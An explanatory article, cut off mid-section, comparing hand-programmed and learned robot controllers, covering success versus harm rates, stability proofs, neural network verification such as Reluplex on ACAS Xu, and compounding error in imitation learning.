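# Learned and hand-programmed robots: what "almost always correct" means for control and safety

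## How programmed and learned robots work, and what counts as correct

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as rules, equations and numerical limits that another engineer can read. A newer approach fits the controller to data. The resulting controller, called a learned policy, is usually a neural network, which performs a long series of arithmetic operations. An automatic training process sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers used in those operations.

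Older, hand-programmed robots still do most of the work. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) say in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and that most deployed robots are single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs such as spray-painting cars.

One such machine is an arm that picks metal parts off a conveyor belt and sets them in a tray 10,000 times a day, in a hall where people also work. Either kind of controller could run it with the same motors, camera and gripper.

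### The hand-programmed arm

The program runs in a loop. A camera photographs the belt, and sensors measure the angles of the arm's joints. Software estimates where the part lies and which way it faces. A planner finds a path for the gripper that clears the edge of the tray, and a tracking routine keeps the arm on that path. A set of limits stops the motion if something goes wrong. *Perception-Driven Manipulation Introduction*, a training exercise for the robot software ROS, has students put together mostly the same components for a single pick-and-place task.

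The planning uses geometry that fits on one line of paper. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, work through an arm with two links of equal length l that moves in a flat plane. If θ₁ is the shoulder angle and θ₂ the elbow angle, the gripper sits at

x = l cos θ₁ + l cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l sin θ₁ + l sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

With half-metre links, a shoulder at 90° and an elbow at −90°, the gripper is half a metre out and half a metre up. The program has to do the reverse calculation (inverse kinematics), finding joint angles that bring the gripper to the part. With obstacles in the way, there may be no neat formula for these angles, and the program then has to search for them numerically.

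No arm follows its plan exactly, so on every cycle the controller measures the error between where the gripper should be and where it is. It then adds a correction proportional to that error: commanded velocity = planned velocity + k × error. If k is 2 per second and the gripper lags by 3 mm, the controller adds 6 mm per second. Engineers choose k by hand, and for some controllers of this type they can prove stability, meaning that the arm settles back onto its path after a disturbance.

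The limits are the simplest part of the program and probably the most important for safety. If a joint exceeds a set speed, a force sensor reads too high, or a person breaks a light beam around the arm, the program stops the arm. An engineer can find each rule and its threshold in the code.

A hand-programmed pipeline works best where little changes. A change in lighting can throw off the position estimate, and the error carries through every later stage. Friction, contact and soft materials are hard to model. Capuano and colleagues point out that a new task often means rewriting goals and constraints at several stages. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes a software library for robot learning, gives the same reasons for preferring learned policies to this older pipeline in a house, though the pipeline suits a factory line.

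### The learned arm

Suppose the engineers now delete the estimating and planning code. A person steers the arm by remote control through hundreds of moves while a computer records camera images and joint positions. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes learning from demonstrations as a form of programming in which the user shows the robot what to do. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output the action recorded with each image.

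Training needs a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's output is from the target. One widely used method is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), in which the network predicts a short run of future joint positions, a chunk, in one go. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, gives its loss as

loss = Σ |predicted action − demonstrated action| + β × D

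The sum runs over the steps of the chunk. During training, the network encodes the demonstrated chunk in a hidden variable z. D measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard bell curve, and β sets how much D counts toward the loss. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss.

This formula has no term for people, fences or trays, so it penalises a one-centimetre error towards the tray as much as one towards someone's hand. No line of code requires the policy to keep clear of people, though it will tend to do so in similar scenes if the demonstrator did.

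Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The arm tries moves, and a formula written by engineers computes a reward after each step, which might be 1 when the part lands in the tray and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. Capuano and colleagues warn that early attempts can involve high speeds, self-collisions and torques beyond the joints' limits. Researchers therefore add emergency stops, or train in a simulator even though it will differ from the real arm.

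Engineers can include safety in the reward, but the expected total is an average, which rare events barely change. Suppose they subtract 100 points whenever the arm strikes a person. A policy that strikes someone once in 10,000 moves loses an average of 0.01 points per move. Raising the share of parts placed by one percentage point would offset that loss.

The most general learned controllers today are vision-language-action models (VLAs). According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), developers start with a network pretrained on web images and text, then train it further to output robot actions. The resulting model takes in camera images, the robot's joint state and a written instruction, which for the factory arm might be "put the metal parts in the tray". Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion weights, and developers trained one well-known model, π0, on about 10,000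 hours of robot data. Capuano and colleagues class these models with behaviour cloning because developers still train them largely to reproduce demonstrations.

A robot can combine both kinds of controller. An ACT policy outputs target joint positions, and a hand-written loop can drive the motors to them. Many otherwise hand-programmed arms use a trained network to locate a part in the camera image. For safety, the comparison that matters is between learned and hand-programmed methods of choosing where the arm moves next.

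### Two meanings of "correct"

Engineers can write a specification, which describes what a program ought to do separately from how it does it. The arm's specification might require that the gripper never leaves a marked box, and that the arm stops within half a second of someone breaking the light beam. Engineers can then check the program against the specification by reading the code, by testing or, in favourable cases, by mathematical proof. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, for instance that the part weighs under 2 kg and the brakes work.

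Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that such a proof establishes less than the word "correct" suggests, because it shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This useless answer meets the specification because nobody thought to rule out 1.

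The gap between the specification and the world is more dangerous. In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. The designers had left the moon out of their model of the world, and Smith saw no reason to think that a proof would have exposed the omission. The factory arm can fail in a similar way. If a supplier sends 3 kg parts, or someone leans a ladder across the planned path, a program that passed every check will drop the part or hit the ladder. Leveson and Thomas (2023) write in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* that many, if not most, software-related accidents happened while the software was operating exactly as its designers had specified.

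The first kind of checking mostly fails for a learned policy because engineers can't write a complete specification. They can specify the outcome (part in tray, nobody touched), but the policy's input is a grid of pixels, and nobody can write down which grids show a metal part lying on its side. So engineers run the policy many times and measure its success rate, which is the share of attempts that end as intended. That rate is always measured over a particular distribution of situations, such as certain parts, lighting and belt speeds.

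A policy's success rate depends on the mix of parts it handles. Suppose 99% of parts are matte and 1% are shiny, and the policy places 99.99% of the matte ones but only 91% of the shiny ones. Its overall success rate is 99.9%. If the supplier changes and half the parts are shiny, the same policy places about 95.5% and leaves about 450 moves a day unfinished, up from 10. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

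Shiny parts could fool the hand-programmed arm's camera software just as badly, and its engineers should measure a success rate too. But they have extra protection, because the speed cap and the marked box can still limit the arm's movement when the position estimate is wrong, provided the joint sensors and brakes work.

Both learned and programmed robots can be deterministic or random, so chance does not explain the difference between them. The hidden variable z in ACT varies during training, but engineers can set it to zero when the arm is in use, and the same image and joint readings then produce the same action. Other learned policies do use randomness. *Smooth Action Chunking Via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning* (2026) tests its method on ACT and on a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a motion. Programs can be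 random as well, since many path planners search by trying random points. Even a fully deterministic policy can behave unexpectedly, because two camera images are never quite identical and nobody has a readable rule for what a slightly different image will produce.

### Unfinished moves and harmful moves

Rachman and colleagues pointed out in November 2026 that an AI-controlled robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it makes 100 mistakes. They added that such mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

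That depends on what a mistake consists of. Two imaginary controllers for the arm show the difference. Policy A finishes 99.9% of its moves and does harm (injury or serious damage) once in 10,000 moves. Program B finishes only 95%, stops safely in nearly all the other cases, and does harm once in 10 million moves. The table is based on the assumption that moves are independent.

| | Policy A | Program B |
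|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.9% | 95% |
| Unfinished moves | 10 a day | 500 a day |
| Harmful moves | 1 a day | 1 in 1,000 days |
| Chance of a day without harm | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year without harm | practically zero | 69% |

A fails to finish 10 moves a day, and one of those failures causes harm. B stops 500 times a day, but is a thousand times less likely to hurt someone on any given move. Ranking the two by success rate would put A first despite its higher risk of harm.

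The last two rows show a form of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. This probability depends on what counts as a failure. If an unfinished move counts, A has roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a day without failure, and B has effectively none. If only harm counts, B does far better. A claim that a robot is "99.9% reliable" therefore means little unless it specifies the time period and what counts as a failure.

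These numbers are invented, and a program could behave like A and a policy like B. B also has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. If a person needs two minutes to clear each stop, 500 stops take more than 16 hours of work a day, and every visit brings someone within reach of the arm. B's record also depends on stopping being safe, which it usually is for an arm bolted to the floor. But a walking robot that cuts its motors halfway down a staircase will fall and could hit someone below.

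Some robot researchers now separate the two kinds of failure. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on safety in robots run by AI agents, classifies each run as harm, safe success or safe incomplete. A run that causes harm counts as harm even if the robot finishes the task. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, use the term "unsafe success" for a run in which the robot reaches its goal but does damage on the way. In their example, a robot is told to move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle is leaning on the can. The robot moves the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary scoring program records a success.

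Simulated robots often complete their tasks unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen policies that each finished more than 90% of a set of tabletop tasks. Each policy broke at least one safety condition in 18 to 28% of runs. The scenes contained no people, and pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm could count as a violation, so we can infer little about injuries from these figures. They do show that success rate is a poor measure of safety. One model, GR00T-N1.7, had a success rate 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B but completed fewer runs without a violation (72.0% against 77.4%).

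### The control problem

To achieve a harm rate like B's, and to have grounds for believing in it, people need some ability to predict what the robot will do, bound the worst it can do, locate the cause of a fault, and remove the fault without disturbing other behaviour. The control problem with learned robots is that these four abilities weaken when engineers fit behaviour to data.

Prediction comes first because people who work beside a machine constantly rely on being able to predict what it will do. Rachman and colleagues treat this as a condition for using a robot at all. To find out what the programmed arm does when a part arrives upside down, an engineer can look for the branch of the code that handles that case, and may discover that there is none. With the learned arm, the practical way to find out is to put a part on the belt upside down and watch. This shows what the arm does with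 that part in that light, but it is weaker evidence of what the arm will do with the next one.

A programmer can easily bound the worst case for a quantity that the program computes. For example, a single line can cap the gripper's speed. ACT has no such line and averages overlapping predictions to get each command, but *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) notes that ACT and related methods give no explicit guarantees on velocity or acceleration. Engineers can add the cap afterwards in a safety filter, a component that changes or blocks unsafe commands. A rule like "never strike a person" is much harder to guarantee if the robot can detect people only through a trained network. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering the operating area, but its page *Responsibly advancing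 AI and robotics* warns that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a missed grasp to show that the same visible failure can have several causes: the position estimate was out of date, the grip was wrong for the object, or the motion came too late. The programmed arm can log its position estimate, chosen grip and timing, so an engineer can compare each with the video. A policy that goes straight from images to joint targets may not contain a separate position estimate to check.

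Researchers are developing ways to trace a learned policy's failures to their causes. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break a policy's internal activity into features that they can study one at a time. They link each feature to the robot's position, movement or surroundings, and alter it to see how the robot's actions change. In simulation and on a physical robot, shifts in these features helped them detect and explain failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead estimates which training demonstrations pushed the policy towards success or failure. Both methods give an engineer somewhere to start looking, but neither locates a fault as precisely as a line number does in a hand-written program.

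Engineers also repair programmed and learned robots differently. If the programmed arm drops heavy parts because its grip force is too low, an engineer changes that value and checks the code that uses it. Engineers usually fix a learned policy by training it on more data. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark that classifies robot failures by step and type, attributed 1,324 failures of one policy, G0.5, to failed or lost grasps. For such policies, it recommends building new demonstrations around the states in which the robot gets stuck and slightly altered versions of those states.

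Retraining on those demonstrations changes weights that the policy also uses for everything else, so fixing how the arm handles shiny parts can change how it handles matte ones. Gao and colleagues include keeping earlier abilities among the things developers have to establish when they adapt a robot. Large programs have a milder form of this problem. Leveson and Thomas ask how anyone can be sure that a change to tens of millions of lines of code has not introduced danger somewhere else. But the arm's program is small, and an engineer can trace what a new grip force affects. After retraining, the engineers have to measure again, because the old 99.9% figure was measured with the previous weights.

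## What can be proved about a controller

A proof about a robot's behaviour always concerns both the controller and a mathematical model of the machine it drives. The simplest such proof fits in a few lines and is enough to show what is missing when a learned policy replaces a written rule.

### A stability proof, step by step

Let x be the distance in millimetres between a gripper and its target, and let u be the correction that the controller commands at each step. Suppose the machine behaves like this:

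x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t)

Without any correction, the distance grows by 10% a step. An engineer chooses the rule u = −0.6x, and substituting it gives

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.6x(t) = 0.5x(t)

The distance halves at every step, from 80 mm to 40, 20 and 10.

Real machines have many interacting variables, and their equations rarely simplify so neatly. Engineers therefore look for a Lyapunov function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a machine that moves in steps: the function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. V = x² works here. Each step halves x, so V becomes (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a quarter of its previous value. This holds for every starting distance, including those nobody has tried.

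Now suppose the command is slightly wrong, by at most e at each step. The worst case is

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + e

If the gripper is more than 2e away, half its distance is more than e, so the next distance must be smaller. If it is within 2e, the next distance is at most 0.5 × 2e + e = 2e, so it stays within 2e. With e = 1 mm and a start at 80 mm, the worst-case distances are 41, 21.5, 11.75 and 6.9 mm, and they continue to fall toward 2 mm.

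The proof depends on the number 1.1 and on e, neither of which can be derived mathematically. If a heavier load raised the 1.1 to 1.7, the same rule would give x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), and the gripper would move steadily away from its target. The rule works for any true value below 1.6, so a rough model is enough, but somebody has to measure the machine well enough to know that its value is below that limit.

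A learned policy usually comes without a value for e. Suppose a network is trained to copy u = −0.6x from recorded moves that all stayed within 100 mm of the target. If its command is never off by more than 1 mm in that range, the same proof applies and the gripper ends up within about 2 mm of the target. If someone then bumps the arm and leaves the gripper 300 mm away, the written formula still gives the right command, −180, but no training example constrained the network's output at that distance. If the network outputs −20, the next distance is 330 − 20 = 310 mm. Even without a bump, a policy's own small errors can carry it outside its training data.

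Even inside the training range, tests establish the error only at the points tested. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, can cover the gaps between those points. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues that used such bounds to extend a stability guarantee from a learned model of a machine to the machine itself. But testing every combination of 100 values for each of six variables already takes a trillion tests, and a camera image contains more than 100,000 numbers.

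The error bound can vary with the state of the machine. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to train controllers to withstand disturbances with this kind of limit. In the gripper example, an error of up to 0.4|x| would be harmless, because the distance would still shrink by at least a tenth at each step.

### Proofs about a neural network

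A verifier is a program that tries to find such bounds by analysing a network's arithmetic instead of sampling its outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the standard problem, in which an engineer supplies a network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unsafe output.

Take a tiny network that turns an offset x between −1 and 1 into a speed:

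speed = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network computes a robot's speed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to know that the speed never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The verifier then splits the region at x = 0. On the right half the second ReLU is always zero, so the speed is at most 1, and the same reasoning applies to the left half. These two small calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9, the verifier could return a counterexample such as x = 1, which the engineer can feed to the network to confirm the violation.

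Verifying a network is hard because n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their solver could still verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

They tried it on prototype software for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was awkwardly large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left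 or right.

Each network has 300 ReLUs, too many to try every combination of on and off. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. During the search, it lets some ReLUs temporarily have impossible values and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. In these tests, it never had more than 69 splits open at once.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions. One proof about a single network took 50 hours, and five other checks timed out. The solver also found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, a fault that the developers intended to fix by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tended to repeat their previous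 advice, and whoever wrote the property hadn't allowed for that.

Each of these properties concerns a single output at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and what the network advises a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the network.

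The search usually found a near-collision in under a minute, and replaying the encounters on the original networks also produced near-collisions. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Bak and Tran did prove safety, but only for the version with rounded inputs and only when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the top of its permitted range.

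Random testing would have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, and found no collision with the controlled aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. An annual competition tests them on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The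 competition still includes the ACAS Xu problems, now with a limit of 116 seconds each.

α,β-CROWN works on the same principle as the two-ReLU example. It encloses the network's output between straight-line bounds, then splits the input region wherever the bounds are too loose. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller regions at once. The tool reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

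The table compares some of the competition's networks with a VLA.

| Network | Weights | Numbers taken in | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated 2D quadrotor | 275 | 6 | A Lyapunov function decreases |
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the encounter |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The image label survives a tiny change in every pixel value |
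| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The image label survives small changes to one or more pixels |
| Most recent VLAs | 3 to 7 billion | Camera images, joint readings and an instruction | None in the competition |

A VLA has only about 20 to 50 times as many weights as VGG-16, but the gap is wider than that suggests because the properties checked on large image networks are so modest. One set of problems, meant for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera moves much further than that between frames.

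VLAs are mostly built from transformers, the type of network behind language models, and transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, but certifies only the behaviour of attention, one component of a transformer, in the first two layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers for large networks usually have to be sound but incomplete, meaning that any proof they return is valid but they may fail to prove a property that is true.

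Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers performance somewhat. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 84% of images correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the correct label under any such change for 66% of images. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, it labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the label for 35%.

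I wouldn't put all of the difficulty down to the number of weights, though.

Bak and Tran's rounding method only requires running the network, so it works on networks of any size, as long as they have few inputs. A VLA with five rounded inputs could be checked exhaustively in the same way. But for a camera image with 150,000 values, each at one of 256 levels, there are more possible images than any computer could enumerate.

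Robotics papers also use the word "verification" more loosely. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes "runtime verification" for VLAs, in which a second trained network scores each proposed sequence of actions for safety in about 184 milliseconds. The score may well help catch bad actions, but it is another learned estimate, so it does not prove anything about them.

A verifier's proof also depends on the verifier's own code being correct. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were recorded as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

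### Training a controller together with its proof

Lyapunov functions for complicated machines are difficult to find by hand, so researchers train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function V. If V meets its conditions, it is a certificate, or proof, that the controller is stable. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses a typical procedure, in which the computer samples states of the machine and adjusts both networks wherever V fails to decrease. It then searches for more such states, adds them to the training data and repeats the process.

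Training alone doesn't prove that a learned certificate is valid. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a certificate can violate its conditions after training. Training checks only a finite number of states, and the chosen type of network may be unable to represent any valid certificate. A verifier therefore has to check the result over the whole region. Li and colleagues show how to pose this as an ordinary verification problem, by checking whether V decreases at each step from every state in the region, with a small tolerance near the target.

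The region matters because few controllers work from every starting state. Suppose the gripper's motor can correct by at most 50 mm a step. From 400 mm away, the next distance is 440 − 50 = 390 mm, and the gripper gradually comes back. From 600 mm, the next distance is 660 − 50 = 610 mm, and the gripper never comes back. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states less than 500 mm away. The hand-written rule has this limit too, even though its formula is valid at every distance.

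A barrier function is a certificate that a machine will stay out of danger, whether or not it reaches its target. The function is negative in the safe region and positive outside, and the proof shows that the machine can never leave the safe region. For the original gripper rule, |x| − 100 is a barrier function as long as the command error is at most 50 mm, because from anywhere within 100 mm, the next distance is at most 0.5 × 100 + 50 = 100 mm. Engineers can also use barrier functions to block unsafe commands while a robot is running.

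Most of the demonstrations involve systems with a handful of variables. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) brought a simulated quadrotor to a hover from various starting positions, using a third network to approximate the quadrotor's motion. Early work mostly assumed that the controller had access to the machine's full state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extended the approach to controllers that receive only sensor measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used data to learn a controller that holds a simulated iron ball at a set height, and a solver confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions were met throughout the chosen region.

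There is less evidence from physical robots, and much of it concerns other methods. In their account of verification, Manganaris and colleagues mention a robot that navigated safely around people using reachability analysis, which computes all the states a machine could reach. That version of the analysis gave probabilities instead of certainties. They also describe monitors that detect errors on real one-armed and two-armed robots during a run, but monitors can't rule out errors beforehand. A certificate proved in simulation carries over to a physical quadrotor only if someone can bound the difference between the simulation and the real machine, including the effects of wind and worn propellers. This is the same e as in the gripper example, and it is much harder to measure on a flying machine.

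### The specification gap

Suppose verifiers became fast enough for a VLA. Engineers would still have to tell them what to prove.

Manganaris and colleagues illustrate a specification with a robot in an office building. One of its rules, written in a notation called temporal logic, is that the robot is never in the conference room when the room is busy. A computer can easily check a sequence of events against this rule, but the logic doesn't define how to determine whether the room is busy. On a real robot, perception software would have to infer that from sensor readings.

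Given coordinates for a robot arm and a person, an engineer can define "no collision" as keeping every point on the arm at least 100 mm from every point on the person. A verifier can check a controller against that requirement. "Do not hurt the child" has no agreed formula over camera pixels, because nobody can list all the pixel grids that show a child. A distance rule wouldn't fully capture harm either, since a robot can hurt a child without touching them, by leaving a hot pan within reach, and can touch a child harmlessly while handing over a toy.

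Researchers can avoid part of this problem by modelling the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to generate the image a camera would record in each state of the machine. A verifier can then follow the loop from state to image to action and back to state, and check a safety rule written in coordinates. The guarantee applies to the generated images, so somebody still has to show that they are close enough to real ones. A kitchen with children would be far harder to model than the control benchmarks used in such work.

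Hand-written perception code has the same gap. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that stops the arm when more than 400 pixels differ from a stored picture of the empty floor. A proof could show that the arm obeys this rule, but not that it stops whenever a child walks in, because a child in grey pyjamas on a grey floor might change only 300 pixels. A light beam avoids this problem because detecting a broken beam takes only one simple sensor, but engineers can fit a light beam to a learned robot too.

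Whether a controller can be proved safe therefore doesn't depend only on whether it was written or learned. Engineers can prove properties of a small network that takes in coordinates, but they can't prove the most important property of a hand-written person detector, which is that it locates people correctly. The practical advantage of the written pipeline is that its camera software usually passes an explicit position to the planner. If that position is within 20 mm of the truth, and the planner keeps the arm at least 120 mm away from it, then the arm stays at least 100 mm from the person. Engineers can prove this and test the 20 mm accuracy separately. A VLA may have no such position, in which case engineers would have to add a separate detector and a filter on its commands to get the same guarantee.

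## How small errors grow over a long task

The factory arm needs a long series of commands to put one part in the tray. If each command has a 99% chance of being right, and a single wrong one ruins the move, a move of 100 commands succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per command, the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For the move to succeed 99% of the time, each command has to be right about 99.99% of the time.

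This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that failures can't be repaired. Real errors often cluster. Suppose the policy makes no mistakes in ordinary light but gets 10% of its steps wrong on the one move in ten when sunlight falls on the belt. Its average error is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of its moves because all the errors occur in the sunlit ones. If errors don't cluster but the robot detects 90% of its failed steps and retries each one once, with the same odds of success, its chance of getting through 100 steps also rises to about 90%.

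One mistake can also make the next more likely. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the main theoretical worry about policies that learn by copying.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

The standard result dates from 2010 and is due to Ross and Bagnell. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set it out before giving their own. Let ε be the chance that a cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visited. Let T be the number of steps, and count one point lost for every step that goes wrong. If the first mistake comes at step 1, the policy may lose all T points. If it comes at step 2, it may lose T − 1, and so on. With a chance of about ε at each step, this gives

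expected loss ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, a policy could lose about 5 points over 100 steps and about 20 over 200. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible loss, which is why people describe the bound as "order εT²". If one mistake didn't lead to others, the loss would only be εT, which is 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

The bound pessimistically assumes that everything after the first mistake may go wrong, because ε describes only the states in the demonstrations. If the arm leaves a part tipped against the edge of the tray, which no demonstrator ever did, the engineers cannot predict from a low ε what the arm will do next. Ross and Bagnell showed that a system with only three states can produce losses of this order, so a better bound needs extra assumptions or different data.

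*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents DAgger, a method that collects training data from the states the robot reaches under its own policy. The partly trained policy controls the robot while an expert records what they would have done in each state. The engineers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The data then include cases like the tipped part, along with the right response.

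DAgger's guarantee also depends on μ, the most loss that a single mistake adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The expected loss is then of order μεT, with ε now measured in the states that the policy itself reaches. If a mistake takes three steps to repair, then μ = 3, and a policy with ε = 0.001 loses about 0.3 points over 100 steps. If the mistake destroys the part, the expert can't repair it, so μ can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also needs an expert throughout training and requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is a safety problem if those mistakes could hurt people.

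### When a longer task costs nothing extra

Ross and Bagnell's bound multiplies two quantities. One is the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at any point in the run, which is at most εT. The other is the most that a run can lose, which is T if every step earns a point. Foster and colleagues found a tighter limit on the first quantity for policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by log(1/p) when it gives probability p to the demonstrated action. With n demonstrations, N policies to choose from and confidence 1 − δ, they proved that

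expected loss ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward for a run, and T doesn't appear. If the only reward is one point for a part in the tray, then R = 1 and a longer task doesn't increase the loss. If every step earns a point, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T.

The proof requires that one of the N policies matches the demonstrator exactly, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The policy also has to use the same weights at every step, as nearly all robot policies do, because otherwise log N grows with T. Human demonstrators are less consistent, and Foster and colleagues proved that when a demonstrator's actions vary in the same state, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T² if every step earns a point.

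The formula also does little to predict how a particular large network will behave. A VLA with 3 billion 16-bit weights has a log N of about 33 billion if every setting of the weights counts as a separate policy, so the bound is meaningless for any realistic number of demonstrations. In the experiments, however, which used a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and held total reward to the same scale, cloned policies fell no further behind the demonstrator as runs got longer.

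### When actions are continuous

A chess program can copy an expert's move exactly, but a robot's actions often vary continuously. If a demonstrator moves an arm at 6 mm per second and the policy commands 6.01, the actions differ, though the difference may not matter. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can reduce the average size of such errors to about 1/n with n examples and still almost never match the expert exactly. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues relies on exact matches, so it doesn't apply here. The effect of a small error depends instead on whether the machine shrinks or magnifies it.

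Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow exponentially even in a machine that settles down by itself. Their proof uses a pair of machines, each with two coordinates, x and y, and two commands, u and v. With one choice of their numbers, the machines are

Machine 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, next y = −0.75x + v

Machine 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, next y = v

With both commands at zero, either machine settles at x = y = 0. In every demonstration x starts at zero, and the expert sends u = −0.75y and v = 0, which brings either machine to rest in one step. The demonstrations are therefore identical for both machines and give the policy no information about which one it is controlling.

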